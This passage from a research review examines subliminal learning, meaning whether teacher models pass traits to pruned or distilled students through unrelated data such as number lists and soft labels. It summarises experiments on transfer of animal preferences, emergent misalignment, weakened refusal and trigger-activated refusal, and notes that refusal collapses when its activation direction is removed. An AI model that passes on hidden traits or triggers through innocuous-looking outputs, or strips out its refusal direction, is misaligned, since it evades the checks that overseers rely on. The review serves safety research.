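
Tang and colleagues counted successes rather than averaging over all training settings, because an average could hide an effect that appears under only some of them. For each pair of models and each animal, they usually combined ten teachers with 30 to 56 student recipes and trained one control per recipe. They counted a student as an "exceedance" if its probability of giving the animal was higher than that of every control for the pair. With 30 recipes, 300 students are compared with the highest of 30 controls, and about 3% would exceed it by chance if the teacher's preference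 had no effect. To estimate how much the count could vary by chance, the researchers shuffled the control labels among students with the same recipe 20,000 times and repeated the count. The chance limit in the table is the share of exceedances that 95% of these shuffles did not surpass. Gains are in percentage points over the control with the same recipe.

| Teacher and student | Students | Beat every control | Chance limit | Median gain | Largest gain |
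|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 6,000 | 97% | 4% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same initialization, different data order | 12,120 | 47% | 3% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different initialization, same data order | 6,000 | 16% | 4% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 26,879 | 19% | 2% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 9,600 | 18% | 4% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 5,520 | 14% | 4% | 2.5 | 18.9 |
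| Same OLMo model | 1,050 | 86% | 6% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, same initialization, different text | 2,100 | 37% | 5% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
| OLMo, different initialization, same text | 1,050 | 48% | 6% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, both different | 2,100 | 37% | 5% | 2.5 | 12.2 |

The gains cover only the students that beat every control, which makes the weaker rows look better than they would if all students were counted. Where Pythia models shared neither starting weights nor data order, only 19% of students beat every control, and their median gain was 0.8 points. Still, an untrained Pythia-160M gives these animals a probability of only about 0.1% to 1.2%, so even 0.8 points can be a large relative increase.

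A second comparison includes every student, successful or not, trained with recipes that both groups used. Averaged over four animals, students identical to their teachers gained 32 points more than students that shared only the initialization. Those students gained 2.2 points more than students that shared neither initialization nor data order. For dogs alone, the differences were 38 and 7 points. Sharing the data order did not help. In Pythia, then, sharing an initialization helps, but most of the effect disappears once the two models are trained separately.

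The OLMo results do not follow this order. Models with the same starting weights but different training text transferred no more than models with nothing in common, and the differences among the three groups of non-identical models are within the noise. Training on different text may push two models further apart than training on the same text in a different order. The OLMo comparison also covers only one animal, the elephant, and few pairs of models.

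### What a shared start means here

In the second row of the table, "same initialization" means that the models had the same random weights before any training. This differs from a pruned student's starting point, although the row looks like the closest match in the table. Each Pythia model then trained separately for 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens. A pruned student starts from what pruning leaves of its teacher's trained weights, so it begins much closer to the teacher than a freshly initialized Pythia model is to any trained model.

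Tang and colleagues also retrained Pythia-160M from the same random weights, on the same data in the same order, but with eight GPUs instead of the 32 EleutherAI had used. Such a change causes tiny numerical differences that accumulate during training. Transfer between the original and the rerun was only about as strong as between models that had seen the data in different orders. Three published Pythia models that supposedly had different starting weights turned out to have the same starting weights and data order as Pythia-160M, with a small disturbance at the first step. They too transferred much less than identical models, and their final weights were about as far from the original's as those of models trained with another data order. Transfer seems to depend more on how close two models' final weights are than on whether the models started from the same weights.

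Checkpoints from a single training run are a better analogy for pruning, because the later model descends from the trained weights of the earlier one. Tang and colleagues took 13 checkpoints of Pythia-160M, from step 75,000 to the end, and trained students from every checkpoint on numbers from teachers based on every checkpoint. The average gain $M_{ts}$ from teacher checkpoint $t$ to student checkpoint $s$ closely followed

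$$M_{ts}\approx a_t\,b_s+c\,e^{-|t-s|/L}$$

Here $a_t$ measures how well the teacher's checkpoint passes on a preference, and $b_s$ measures how well the student's checkpoint acquires one. The last term adds a bonus when the two checkpoints are close together in training, and $L$ sets how quickly the bonus fades as they get further apart. For dogs, the product $a_tb_s$ alone explained 96.7% of the variation, and adding the bonus raised this to 98.3%. The bonus mattered more in other versions of the model, where the largest increase was from 84.9% to 94.7%.

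The outermost checkpoints are 68,000 steps apart, or about 143 billion tokens, compared with the 94 billion tokens of recovery distillation that NVIDIA gave its Llama students. That much further training did not by itself prevent transfer, and each checkpoint's own strengths mattered more than the gap between them. This is some evidence that traits could transfer to a Minitron student. But the checkpoints have the same shape and parts, and nothing damaged the model between them as pruning does.

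### Some models send better than they receive

In the hard-label experiments, teachers had near-perfect preferences even at early checkpoints, but transfer stayed weak until it rose sharply later in pretraining. The abilities to pass on a preference and to acquire one were separate. Teachers built on Pythia-160M's checkpoint at step 85,000 influenced later checkpoints more than that checkpoint, which was a poor student for nearly every teacher.

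The soft-label experiments showed the same split much earlier. A teacher from step 2,000 could pass its preference to a student from late in training, but late teachers passed almost nothing to a student from step 2,000. This held in all 33 sets of checkpoints the researchers tested.

Finished models differ in the same way. One retrained Pythia-160M, whose learning rate fell on a slightly different schedule, passed a preference for dogs strongly to the original but picked up little from it. After long enough training, the original gained more from teachers made from the retrained model than a copy of the retrained model did. This happened with only two student models in 72 comparisons. A model's role can also depend on the trait, since the imbalances were much smaller for cats, lions and pigs than for dogs.

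A pruned student could therefore fail to pick up a trait for reasons that have little to do with how much it inherited. Pruning might damage its general ability to acquire traits, which immature checkpoints also lack, and recovery distillation may or may not restore that ability. The student could also be unusually good at acquiring traits, but nobody has measured either possibility.

### Soft labels across model sizes

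Recovery distillation uses soft labels, and the results with soft labels look quite different. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned teachers on about 8,000 synthetic documents that mention in passing how much people love a particular animal, such as bears. They then had the student generate continuations of ordinary text and trained it to match the teacher's probabilities at each position, with reverse KL as the loss. A filter excluded any continuation that named an animal. Control students learned from a placebo teacher, which was fine-tuned on similar documents without animals.

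The researchers tested bears and lions in all 100 ordered pairings of ten Pythia-160M versions, and every student gave the target animal a higher probability than its control did. It made no consistent difference whether the teacher and student were identical, shared only their starting weights or data order, or shared neither. Part of this transfer comes from the teacher's probabilities for the animal names themselves, which the next section examines.

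Preferences for bears also transferred between models of different sizes and families. In 26 of 30 pairs of different models, the average gain was at least 2 points and clearly above zero. The pairs included Pythia models of various sizes, an OLMo model from AMD, and small models from two generations of Qwen. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the student gained more from a teacher built on the other model than from one built on its own base model, and in five of those 13, the more effective teacher had the weaker preference.

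All four exceptions had a teacher with a billion or more parameters and Pythia-160M as the student. Pythia-160M acquired little even from Pythia-410M, but as a teacher it passed its own preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters about as well as to itself. In compression the teacher is larger than the student, so these results suggest that the student may not acquire every trait its teacher has.

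The size ratio doesn't explain the weakness. Pythia-1B is about 2.5 times the size of Pythia-410M, roughly the same ratio as Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.2 3B, yet transfer between the two Pythia models was about equal in both directions. Transfer among the 1B, 1.4B and 2.8B models showed no clear imbalance either. The problem seems specific to Pythia-160M, and perhaps to the loss. With forward KL over the full vocabulary, the loss that NVIDIA and Mistral use, transfer between Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M was almost equal in both directions. With number lists, transfer from 410M to 160M was also no weaker on average than the reverse.

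Another test came even closer to recovery distillation by using forward KL on real text instead of the student's own writing. Every Pythia-160M student preferred bears more strongly than its control did. But each student was the same model as its teacher and trained only with LoRA.

### The steering-vector account

Blank and colleagues tested their steering-vector account by giving Qwen2.5-7B a system prompt expressing a love of cats and measuring how the prompt changed its hidden channels. They then measured how training on the resulting numbers changed the student's channels when it had only a neutral prompt:

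$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\text{trait prompt},x)-h(\text{neutral prompt},x)\big]$$

$$v_{\text{student}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(\text{neutral prompt},x)-h(\text{neutral prompt},x)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the list of hidden channels in the original model, $h_{\text{student}}$ is the same list after training, and the averages are over requests for numbers, $x$. The two vectors became steadily more similar during training, but for a student trained on ordinary numbers, the cosine similarity stayed near 0.1.

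When the researchers removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ while the teacher was writing numbers, the students acquired almost no preference for cats. When they added it to a model with no cat prompt, students trained on that model's numbers acquired the preference. Undoing the student's shift along $v_{\text{student}}$ removed more than half of the trained preference, so the vector explains much, but not all, of the effect.

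The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, the more strongly a vector could make the original model name an animal, the more often a trained student named it (rank correlation 0.75). Neither the vector nor the training worked for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs.

Blank and colleagues tested the account across models by checking whether steering one model towards a trait made it better at predicting text that another model had written under the same trait. They did not train any students for this test. Steering OLMo 3 made its predictions of Qwen2.5's numbers worse, and did not improve its predictions of text where the trait was visible. Steering helped most reliably when the same model had written the text, but it also helped in every combination of OLMo 3's Instruct and Think versions. A pruned student and its teacher are more like these two versions than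 like Qwen and OLMo, at least if pruning leaves the relevant direction mostly intact.

Tang and colleagues' results give reason not to rely on this account alone. In Pythia-160M, the effect of a teacher's steering vector predicted essentially nothing about transfer beyond what the strength of the teacher's preference already predicted. The vectors were no better at predicting transfer to other models.

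*Beyond Owls* tested the idea on skills by training a steering vector directly on letter counting. The vector raised accuracy to 48.8%, compared with 59.8% for the best subliminally trained student. On counts above the range used in training, that student was right 11.1% of the time and the steered model was never right. A pruned student might therefore acquire some traits even if pruning distorts the steering direction, or it might fail to acquire a skill that no single direction can represent.

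*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that most of the transfer in its experiments depended on a few "divergence tokens", where teachers with different preferences would have predicted different tokens. Early layers were also critical, and fine-tuning a single one was enough for transfer. NVIDIA's depth-pruned Llama student keeps its teacher's early layers, which somewhat favours transfer. But the effect was fragile, and paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

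### Weak and failed transfer between larger models

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* directly tests trait transfer with Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model generated 40,000 number sequences under a prompt for owls and 40,000 under a prompt for malicious behaviour. Before training, the sequences in each set were ranked by how much the trait prompt raised their probability under the student model, and the student then trained on the top 10,000 from each set. This selection should have favoured transfer between models, because it used each student's own probabilities to pick the sequences most strongly linked to the trait.

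| Student | Owls, own base model as teacher | Owls, other two models as teachers | Malicious, own base model | Malicious, other two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.4% | 1.0% and 2.1% | 45.2% | 0.4% and 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 1.0% and 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.4% and 0.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.3% | 2.1% and 1.5% | 8.2% | 0.2% and 0.4% |

Qwen and Llama name owls about 1% of the time without any training, so the cross-model students barely moved, if at all. Poor data selection does not seem to be the cause, since in five of the six cross-model cases for owls, the selected sequences scored higher than those in the corresponding same-model case. Both Qwen students trained on other models' numbers moved towards the trait in the first 25 steps, but they ended training with a smaller shift than they had at step 25.

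The Llama results for malicious answers are uninformative, since Llama hardly acquired that trait even from its own numbers.

In *Beyond Owls*, letter-counting skill did not transfer from a teacher based on Qwen3.6-35B to NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano. After training on the teacher's unrelated answers, Nemotron counted correctly 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.3% for its control and 9.8% before training. Direct training on the task raised its accuracy to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the skill.

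Nemotron may have failed partly because it had no existing skill for the training to strengthen. The answers were spread evenly from 0 to 10, so always guessing the same number would score 9.1%, and Nemotron started barely above that. The Qwen student started at 27.3%. The same researchers also tried to pass on an entirely new skill, predicting the outputs of a random neural network. A student trained on sampled text did no better than always giving the average answer, even though it came from the same base model as its teacher.

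### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict between results on number lists comes from differences in statistical power. Tang and colleagues measured exact probabilities and trained thousands of students in each group. They typically found a cross-model gain of one to three points, in a minority of students. A gain that small would be hard to distinguish from noise in an experiment where a few students name owls 1% or 2% of the time. The small positive results and the null results are therefore compatible, and both sides agree that transfer is far stronger between identical models.

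Training length explains some of the rest. In Pythia, average transfer between different models was still rising after 20 passes through the data, while transfer between identical models peaked after three to ten. Students trained for 20 passes had noticeably worse language ability, though transfer between different models was detectable well before that point. In OLMo, transfer between different models peaked early and then declined, and the training barely harmed language ability. More training therefore does not always make up for different weights.

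Transfer also depends on the trait. Among Pythia students that shared only the initialization with their teachers and beat every control, the median gain was 10.4 points for dogs but 0.4 for pigs. When students shared only the data order with their teachers, transfer of the preference for lions was not clearly above chance. A test using a single animal could therefore make the same pair of models look closely related or unrelated, depending on the animal.

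The effect of model size is harder to isolate, because the larger models had also learned to follow instructions. Small and large models may also encode the trait differently in the numbers. Tang and colleagues replaced a Pythia teacher's sequences with randomly drawn ones that preserved only how often each number came first, and 40% to 92% of the transfer between identical models remained. In OLMo, 5% to 36% remained. In earlier experiments on larger chat models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. Small models may pass on preferences through simpler statistics that other models can learn more easily, though nobody tested whether this explains transfer between different Pythia models.

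All the negative results with trained students come from hard labels. In the soft-label experiments that succeeded, the students had at most a few billion parameters and the traits were simple preferences for animals, trees and colours. None of these experiments used soft labels between unrelated models with 7 billion parameters or more, so the lack of any same-model advantage in Pythia may not carry over to Llama or Mistral.

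### What to expect from a pruned student

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes NVIDIA's corrected Llama teacher to prefer dogs, then trains one of its pruned students on numbers the teacher generates. At the low end, the student would behave like an unrelated model of another size, and about one run in five would beat every control, typically by a point or two. At the high end, it would behave like a later checkpoint of its teacher, and most runs would show a large gain. Pythia pairs with the same random initialization fall in between, with 47% of runs beating every control, typically by 6 points.

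A Minitron student plausibly ranks above those Pythia pairs, since it inherits trained weights and then had less than a third as much separate training. Llama 3.2 1B is a much weaker candidate. Meta pruned it more heavily and trained it on up to 30 times as many tokens as each Pythia model, so it could easily be at the bottom of the range. Both placements are inferences by analogy, and the percentages come from models with 160 to 410 million parameters. The ranking is more likely than the percentages to hold for larger models, though the OLMo results cast some doubt on the ranking too.

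With soft labels, simple preferences will probably pass to many pruned students whether or not the inherited weights help, because they also passed between most of the unrelated models. A very small student of a large teacher could still be an exception, since the results for Pythia-160M were weak. A positive soft-label result would therefore show that a pruned student can acquire its teacher's trait, but not that the inherited weights caused it.

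## The routes by which a trait can reach a pruned student

Suppose a developer prunes a model that prefers owls, restores the pruned student by training it on the teacher's logits, and later fine-tunes it on answers the teacher wrote. The finished student prefers owls too. The preference could have come from the weights that survived pruning, the teacher's logits, or the teacher's answers. Only training on the answers resembles the original number-sequence experiments, and only if the answers have nothing to do with owls.

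Each route would leave different evidence. A trait carried by the weights should be present before the student is trained on any of the teacher's outputs, and it should appear even if the student is retrained with a teacher that lacks the trait. A trait carried by the probabilities should reach the student even when none of the training text came from the teacher, and it should weaken if the loss excludes the words that express it. If the text carries the trait, a student should acquire it when trained on the text alone, without the probabilities, but a control student trained on a trait-free teacher's answers to the same prompts should not acquire it.

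Checking whether the weights carry a trait is difficult because a freshly pruned student can barely write a sentence, so it can't reliably answer a test question such as what its favourite animal is.

### Refusal after pruning

Refusal of harmful requests is the trait with the most evidence, since nearly all chat models have it. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed layers from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters, one each from the OLMo 2, SmolLM2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. They removed the layers that changed the hidden channels least, an eighth to a quarter of each model. The models refused 66% to 97% of a set of unsafe requests before pruning and 29% to 51% afterwards.

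General damage probably explains some of that fall. Dhoka and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained one of 27 phrases near the beginning, so a model that writes nonsense counts as not refusing. The pruned Llama model produced readable JSON for only 10% of the prompts that asked for it. A trait can therefore disappear from a pruned model's answers while much of what produced it remains in the weights.

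In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) studied what remains of refusal after pruning. They set half the weights of Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct to zero without retraining. Earlier work had found that refusal in such models depends largely on one direction in the model's activations. Researchers compute this direction by subtracting the average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones. Every pruned model still had such a direction. Removing it made the model comply with many more harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

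In four of the five pruned models, however, the direction worked best at a different layer or token position. It stayed in the same place in all four models that Chhabra and Khalili compressed by storing the weights less precisely. The pruning was unstructured, which leaves every layer and hidden channel in place, so removing whole layers or channels would probably disturb the direction more. The result mildly supports the steering-vector account of subliminal learning, because a trait of this kind can survive the loss of half the weights, though not necessarily at the same layer or token position as in the teacher.

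How well a trait survives also depends on how many components support it. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) note in *Addition by Subtraction* that removing a small number of neurons can badly weaken refusal. They fine-tuned four models while gradually removing those neurons, which forced other parts of the network to take over. The resulting models resisted later pruning much better. Two teachers that refuse equally often could therefore produce very different pruned students. Minitron's activity-based ranking does not account for how many components support a trait.

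A trait that has disappeared from a model's answers can also be easy to restore. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) covers chat models that stopped refusing after fine-tuning on harmless data. Even after 5,000 harmless examples, training on 50 safety examples was enough to restore refusal. Without any training, starting the answer with "I'm sorry" cut the rate of unsafe answers from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version of Llama 3.1 8B and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. The model must still have been able to recognize harmful requests, because two added words could hardly have taught it to.

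Fine-tuning caused that loss, not pruning. But if pruned models behave similarly, the weights and the teacher's outputs can't be treated as rival explanations, because the weights might contain a dormant trait that a little training on the teacher's outputs reactivates.

### What retraining brings back

Dhoka and colleagues then retrained each pruned model on answers written by its unpruned original. Such pairs of a teacher and its own pruned student are rare in this literature. The retraining was much lighter than NVIDIA's recovery distillation, using 1 to 4.5 million tokens of text and no logits. The six data pools covered structured output, function calling (requests to outside software), instruction following, maths, safety and general questions. The safety pool contained harmful and harmless requests with the teacher's answers, so the training data explicitly included the teacher's refusals.

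The Qwen teacher is a useful case because, oddly, it also refuses about half of all harmless test requests. The table shows how this trait fared under different data mixes. Dhoka and colleagues report a combined safety score for each mix, and the figures marked "about" are calculated from that score.

| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Safety data in the mix | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
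| Unpruned teacher | – | 97% | 51% |
| Pruned, equal mix, 1 million tokens | one-sixth | about 99% | 59% |
| Pruned, equal mix, 4.5 million tokens | one-sixth | about 98% | 52% |
| Pruned, mix weighted by damage | roughly 5% | about 68% | 9% |
| Pruned, no safety data | none | 50% | 6% |

The student regained both the teacher's caution and its tendency to be too cautious when trained on an equal mix of safety data and other data, but regained neither without the safety data. Pruning can thus remove a trait, and training on the teacher's outputs can restore it. The transfer here was not subliminal, however, because the training data contained the refusals that the student learned to imitate.

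The student in the last row comes closer to the owl experiments. It trained on JSON, maths and other answers from an over-cautious teacher, and did not become over-cautious. This is only slight evidence against quick transfer through unrelated text, because most of those answers were helpful replies to harmless requests, which openly teach a model to comply. The experiment also had no control student trained on the outputs of a less cautious teacher.

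### How probabilities carry a trait in the open

Recovery distillation can pass on a teacher's preference for owls even through ordinary text that the teacher did not write, because the student also learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible next words. Suppose that after the words "We took a photo of the", the teacher gives "owl" a probability of 0.3% and the student gives it 0.1%. Soft-label training raises the student's logit for "owl" in proportion to the difference, 0.002, whatever the next word in the text is. The same thing happens at every position where the teacher gives "owl" a higher probability than the student does.

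Now suppose the student trains only on text the teacher wrote. In 1,000 sentences the teacher writes "owl" about three times, and a filter deletes those three sentences. Each of the remaining 997 lowers the student's logit for "owl" by 0.001 because the word never appears. So training on the teacher's filtered text very slightly lowers the logit, while training on the same teacher's probabilities raises it, at least at these positions.

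Tang and colleagues tested how much soft-label transfer works in this open way. Their Pythia-160M teacher, which had a preference for bears, gave "bear" a probability of 28% after prompts about favourite animals, up from 0.1%. The transfer persisted when they restricted the loss to the teacher's $K$ most likely tokens at each position, and it was strongest when $K$ was between 5 and 30. The teacher ranked bear-related tokens in its top ten more than a hundred times as often as the original model did, even though the students' training text had been screened for references to bears.

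Next, they deleted 43 tokens from both models' logits before computing the probabilities. These were all the single-token spellings of ten animal names, including "bear". With $K$ at 10, transfer between identical models dropped sharply but stayed above the level of the control students. Almost no transfer remained when the teacher was Pythia-160M and the student was the larger Pythia-410M.

Two effects could explain this pattern. Animal names in the teacher's probabilities can pass the trait to any student that shares the teacher's vocabulary, whatever its weights. The transfer that remains after the names are removed seems to need a closer match between the models, as transfer through number lists does. A pruned student would then be certain to pick up the trait from the animal names, and its inherited weights would matter only for the remaining transfer.

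However, the remainder is only an upper limit on hidden transfer. "Bears" without a space before it is two tokens in Pythia's vocabulary, so it stayed in the loss, as did related words that were not on the list. Madl's experiments with omitted tokens showed how much such related tokens can carry. NVIDIA also trains on the whole vocabulary, which leaves even more room for open transfer. With the 1,000 most likely tokens, "bear" was in the loss at 28% of positions, while with the full vocabulary it is in the loss at every position.

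Transfer was about as strong with real text as with the students' own writing, including from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. A few hundred different passages, used repeatedly, gave about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did. Recovery distillation uses billions of tokens, so a shortage of data is unlikely to prevent transfer to a pruned student.

It is harder to predict how much of a trait a particular teacher will pass on. Tang and colleagues trained several teachers to prefer bears, using documents that differed only in where or how they stated the preference. Statements in the first quarter of each document gave the teacher about as strong a preference as statements in the last quarter, but much less of it reached the students. First-person statements made the teacher's preference stronger but the students' weaker. These results cover only one animal and one small model, but they suggest that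 a teacher's answer when asked for its favourite animal is a poor guide to how strongly the preference shows in its probabilities on ordinary text.

### Misalignment without teacher-written text

Misalignment isn't tied to one obvious word, as a preference for bears is, but Askin and colleagues found that it still passes through the teacher's probabilities, even when the student writes all the training text. In this method, called on-policy distillation, the student answers a prompt and the teacher supplies only its probability for each token the student chose. Training then makes a token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely if the teacher gives it a lower one.

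The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, the parent of several of the pruned models discussed above. Before training, the student gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of the test questions, while the misaligned teachers did so for 83.3%.

| What the student learned from | Who wrote the answers | Misaligned after training on varied prompts | Misaligned after training on maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
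| Text only | Teacher | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Teacher's probability for each chosen token | Student | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Teacher's full probabilities | Teacher | 71.5% | 31.8% |

Maths problems transferred much less, although the students trained on more than six times as many of them as varied prompts. The on-policy result may arise because the student occasionally writes misaligned answers by itself and the teacher only reinforces them. Askin and colleagues tested this by having another model remove misaligned answers before each training step. This removed 15% to 20% of the answers, but just as much misalignment transferred.

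In another experiment, the text and the probabilities came from different models. One teacher, based on Qwen3-14B, had become misaligned through training on medical tutoring, and another through training on summaries of sports texts. Students trained on the medical teacher's probabilities gave misaligned answers 52.8% of the time when that teacher had also written the text, and 51.7% when the sports teacher had. With the sports teacher's probabilities, the figures were 16.4% when it had also written the text and 12.8% when the medical teacher had. When a student learns from both, the source of the probabilities therefore affects its misalignment far more than the source of the text.

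Another of their experiments comes closest to recovery distillation. The student was trained to match a misaligned teacher's full probabilities on the reference solutions to a set of maths problems. The teacher had not written these solutions, and their subject was unrelated to the trait. The student still gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time, compared with 28.0% when the teacher had written the solutions. Both figures are well above the untrained model's 6.7%, but without a comparison to a control student, part of the rise could come from training on maths.

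All these students were complete copies of the model their teacher came from. Nobody has repeated the experiment with a pruned student, and the results for bears don't settle what would happen. A teacher can openly influence any model through an animal's name, but it is less clear which tokens in a maths solution could reveal misalignment. The transfer of misalignment may therefore depend more on matching weights.

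Aligned teachers transferred their behavior more effectively than misaligned ones. When Askin and colleagues reversed the experiment by training misaligned students on an aligned teacher's outputs, all three methods brought misalignment back to nearly its original level. They suggest this is because the models had already received extensive safety training. If so, a pruned student may recover its teacher's long-standing traits more readily than it acquires recently added ones.

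### How much of a trait teacher-written text passes on

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured what share of a teacher's trait reaches a student through text alone. Their teachers were Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen2.5 7B, with refusal weakened to varying degrees by shifting the hidden channels against the refusal direction. Each teacher answered the same harmless questions, up to 1,000 of them, and a copy of the original model trained on the answers. A control student trained on answers from the teacher in its normal state. The researchers then gave every model 100 harmful requests and counted the unsafe answers. The transfer ratio is

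$$\tau=\frac{\text{student's rate}-\text{control student's rate}}{\text{weakened teacher's rate}-\text{normal teacher's rate}}$$

A ratio of 0 means nothing transferred, and 1 means the student changed as much as the teacher. The control students gave unsafe answers to 2% of requests with Llama and 6% with Qwen. The rates for the normal teachers were 1% and 4%, respectively.

| Model | Weakened teacher, unsafe answers | Student, unsafe answers | Transfer ratio |
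|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14% | 1% | −0.08 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
| Llama 2 7B | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Llama 2 7B | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

The last Qwen ratio, for example, is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 0.61. Qwen students became less safe as their teachers did. Llama students hardly changed until their teacher complied with nearly everything, so a test with a mildly altered teacher could miss a trait that a strongly altered teacher would pass on.

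These ratios may not measure subliminal learning. The answers were in ordinary language, so a weakened teacher's answers may have been visibly different, perhaps with fewer warnings. König and colleagues also did not test shifting the channels in random directions, so some of the effect could come from disturbing the teacher in any direction. In Llama's most extreme setting, 19% of the teacher's answers to the harmful requests were broken. The students were also unpruned copies of their teachers' original models, so the ratios are best read as what a pruned student might reach under favourable conditions.

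Number lists give a student less information than soft labels, which carry some at every position. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* measures how much a trait prompt changed the probability of each token in sequences written by Qwen2.5. On average, the five most affected tokens accounted for 67% of the total change for owls and 71% for malicious answers. A student that learns from text alone therefore depends on its responses at a handful of positions, and it loses most of the signal if pruning has altered them.

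Abilities may pass through number lists more easily than preferences do. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on the training questions of ARC-Challenge, a school science test, had it write number sequences, and trained the smaller Qwen3-0.6B on them. The smaller model's score on new ARC questions rose from 50.0% to 56.3%, whereas sequences from a teacher without the science training lowered it to 47.4%. Unlike the letter-counting experiment in *Beyond Owls*, this one showed transfer between models of different sizes.

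The result needs repeating, since most settings had only one run and a small Gemma student barely improved on the same test. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions may also have taught the teacher more about answering such questions than about science. It would be interesting if either could pass to a student through numbers, but skill at multiple-choice questions and knowledge of science are different traits.

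### Behaviour that depends on a trigger

A trait can also stay hidden until a model's input contains a particular trigger. Mansurov and colleagues made teachers refuse when a trigger appeared, then trained students on data without triggered examples. The teachers refused almost every time the trigger appeared. Students that learned from the teachers' text refused 1.7% of the time on average, no more than the 2.2% of the original models. Students that learned from logits averaged 20.5%. The highest rate was 85.5% in a student of the teacher's size and 56.5% in a smaller one.

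Whether this kind of trait transferred depended mostly on the training objective. Recovery distillation trains a pruned student with the same method that transferred the trait, and training texts that look clean offer little protection. However, transfer rates varied widely between triggers, and none of the students was pruned from its teacher.

A student can also learn such a habit without its teacher. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) put some triggered examples into the students' training data and added control students that had no teacher. In some conditions, the Llama and Gemma controls learned the habit almost as well as the distilled students. The Qwen student, the smallest of the three, needed its teacher, whose influence came mostly through its text. Even when student and teacher both had the habit, they often differed in which inputs triggered it, with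 some students reacting to a wider range than their teachers and others to a narrower one.

One of these pairs had Llama 3.2 3B as the teacher and Llama 3.2 1B as the student. Meta pruned both from Llama 3.1 8B, although Sumit and colleagues treat them as having different base models. The student was not pruned from the teacher, and the experiment was not designed to show whether their shared origin helped the trait transfer.

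### When teacher and student share a trait

Finding the same trait in a released student and its teacher is therefore weak evidence of subliminal learning. Suppose that Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B both favoured the same animal. The smaller model could have acquired that preference without any hidden signal in unrelated data. It could have kept the preference from its starting weights, or learned it from the probabilities the larger model assigned to the animal's name, from web text that both models were trained on, or from later fine-tuning that the same company applied to both.

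Knowing when the teacher acquired the trait can rule out some of these routes. If researchers give the teacher a new preference for an animal after the student has been pruned, the preference can't have come with the student's weights or from the models' earlier training. If the student then acquires it from outputs that neither mention the animal nor include its probability, and a control student does not, subliminal learning becomes the most likely explanation. This would not show that the inherited weights made the transfer possible, since a student of the same shape with unrelated weights might have learned the preference too.

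## How to test a pruned student directly

Nobody seems to have published an owl test on a pruned student and its own teacher. In the closest published experiment, Blank and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B to love cats, then trained five sizes of Qwen2.5 on the number sequences it generated. The table shows how often each model named cats as its favourite animal. The 7B figure after training is the average of six runs.

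| Student | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.4% | 2.1% |

Only the copy of the teacher picked up the preference. The other four models share the teacher's developer and model family but not its pretraining run, and that was not enough for the preference to transfer. A pruned student also inherits weights from its teacher, and the experiment below would test whether those weights make transfer possible.

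### The teacher and its numbers

Llama 3.1 8B is the natural teacher, since the Llama Minitron models and Llama 3.2 1B and 3B all descend from it. Researchers would first need to find a trait that passes between two copies of it, and results so far conflict. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, students of a prompted Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (the version trained to follow instructions) named the target animal almost 100% of the time. Nief and colleagues found almost no transfer of preferences for cats, eagles or wolves in the same model. In the successful experiment, researchers used 30,000 sequences instead of 10,000 and searched for good training settings, which may explain the difference.

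It makes sense to start with the settings that worked, try about ten animals, and keep the five that transfer most reliably between copies. Steering tests can narrow the list beforehand. Choosing animals this way does not bias the later comparison, as long as nobody has seen the pruned students' results yet.

The prompted teacher then generates filtered number sequences, as in the owl experiments, and the same model without the prompt generates the control students' data. All students train on the same sets of numbers, so differences between them can't come from the data. Adding the prompt only after the students exist also rules out transfer during pruning or recovery distillation.

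Each request to the teacher needs its own random seed. One published set of cat sequences reused a single seed for about 30,000 requests. As a result, the first number in each answer was about as varied as a random pick from 100 equally likely values, compared with nearly 800 when each request has a new seed.

### The students to compare

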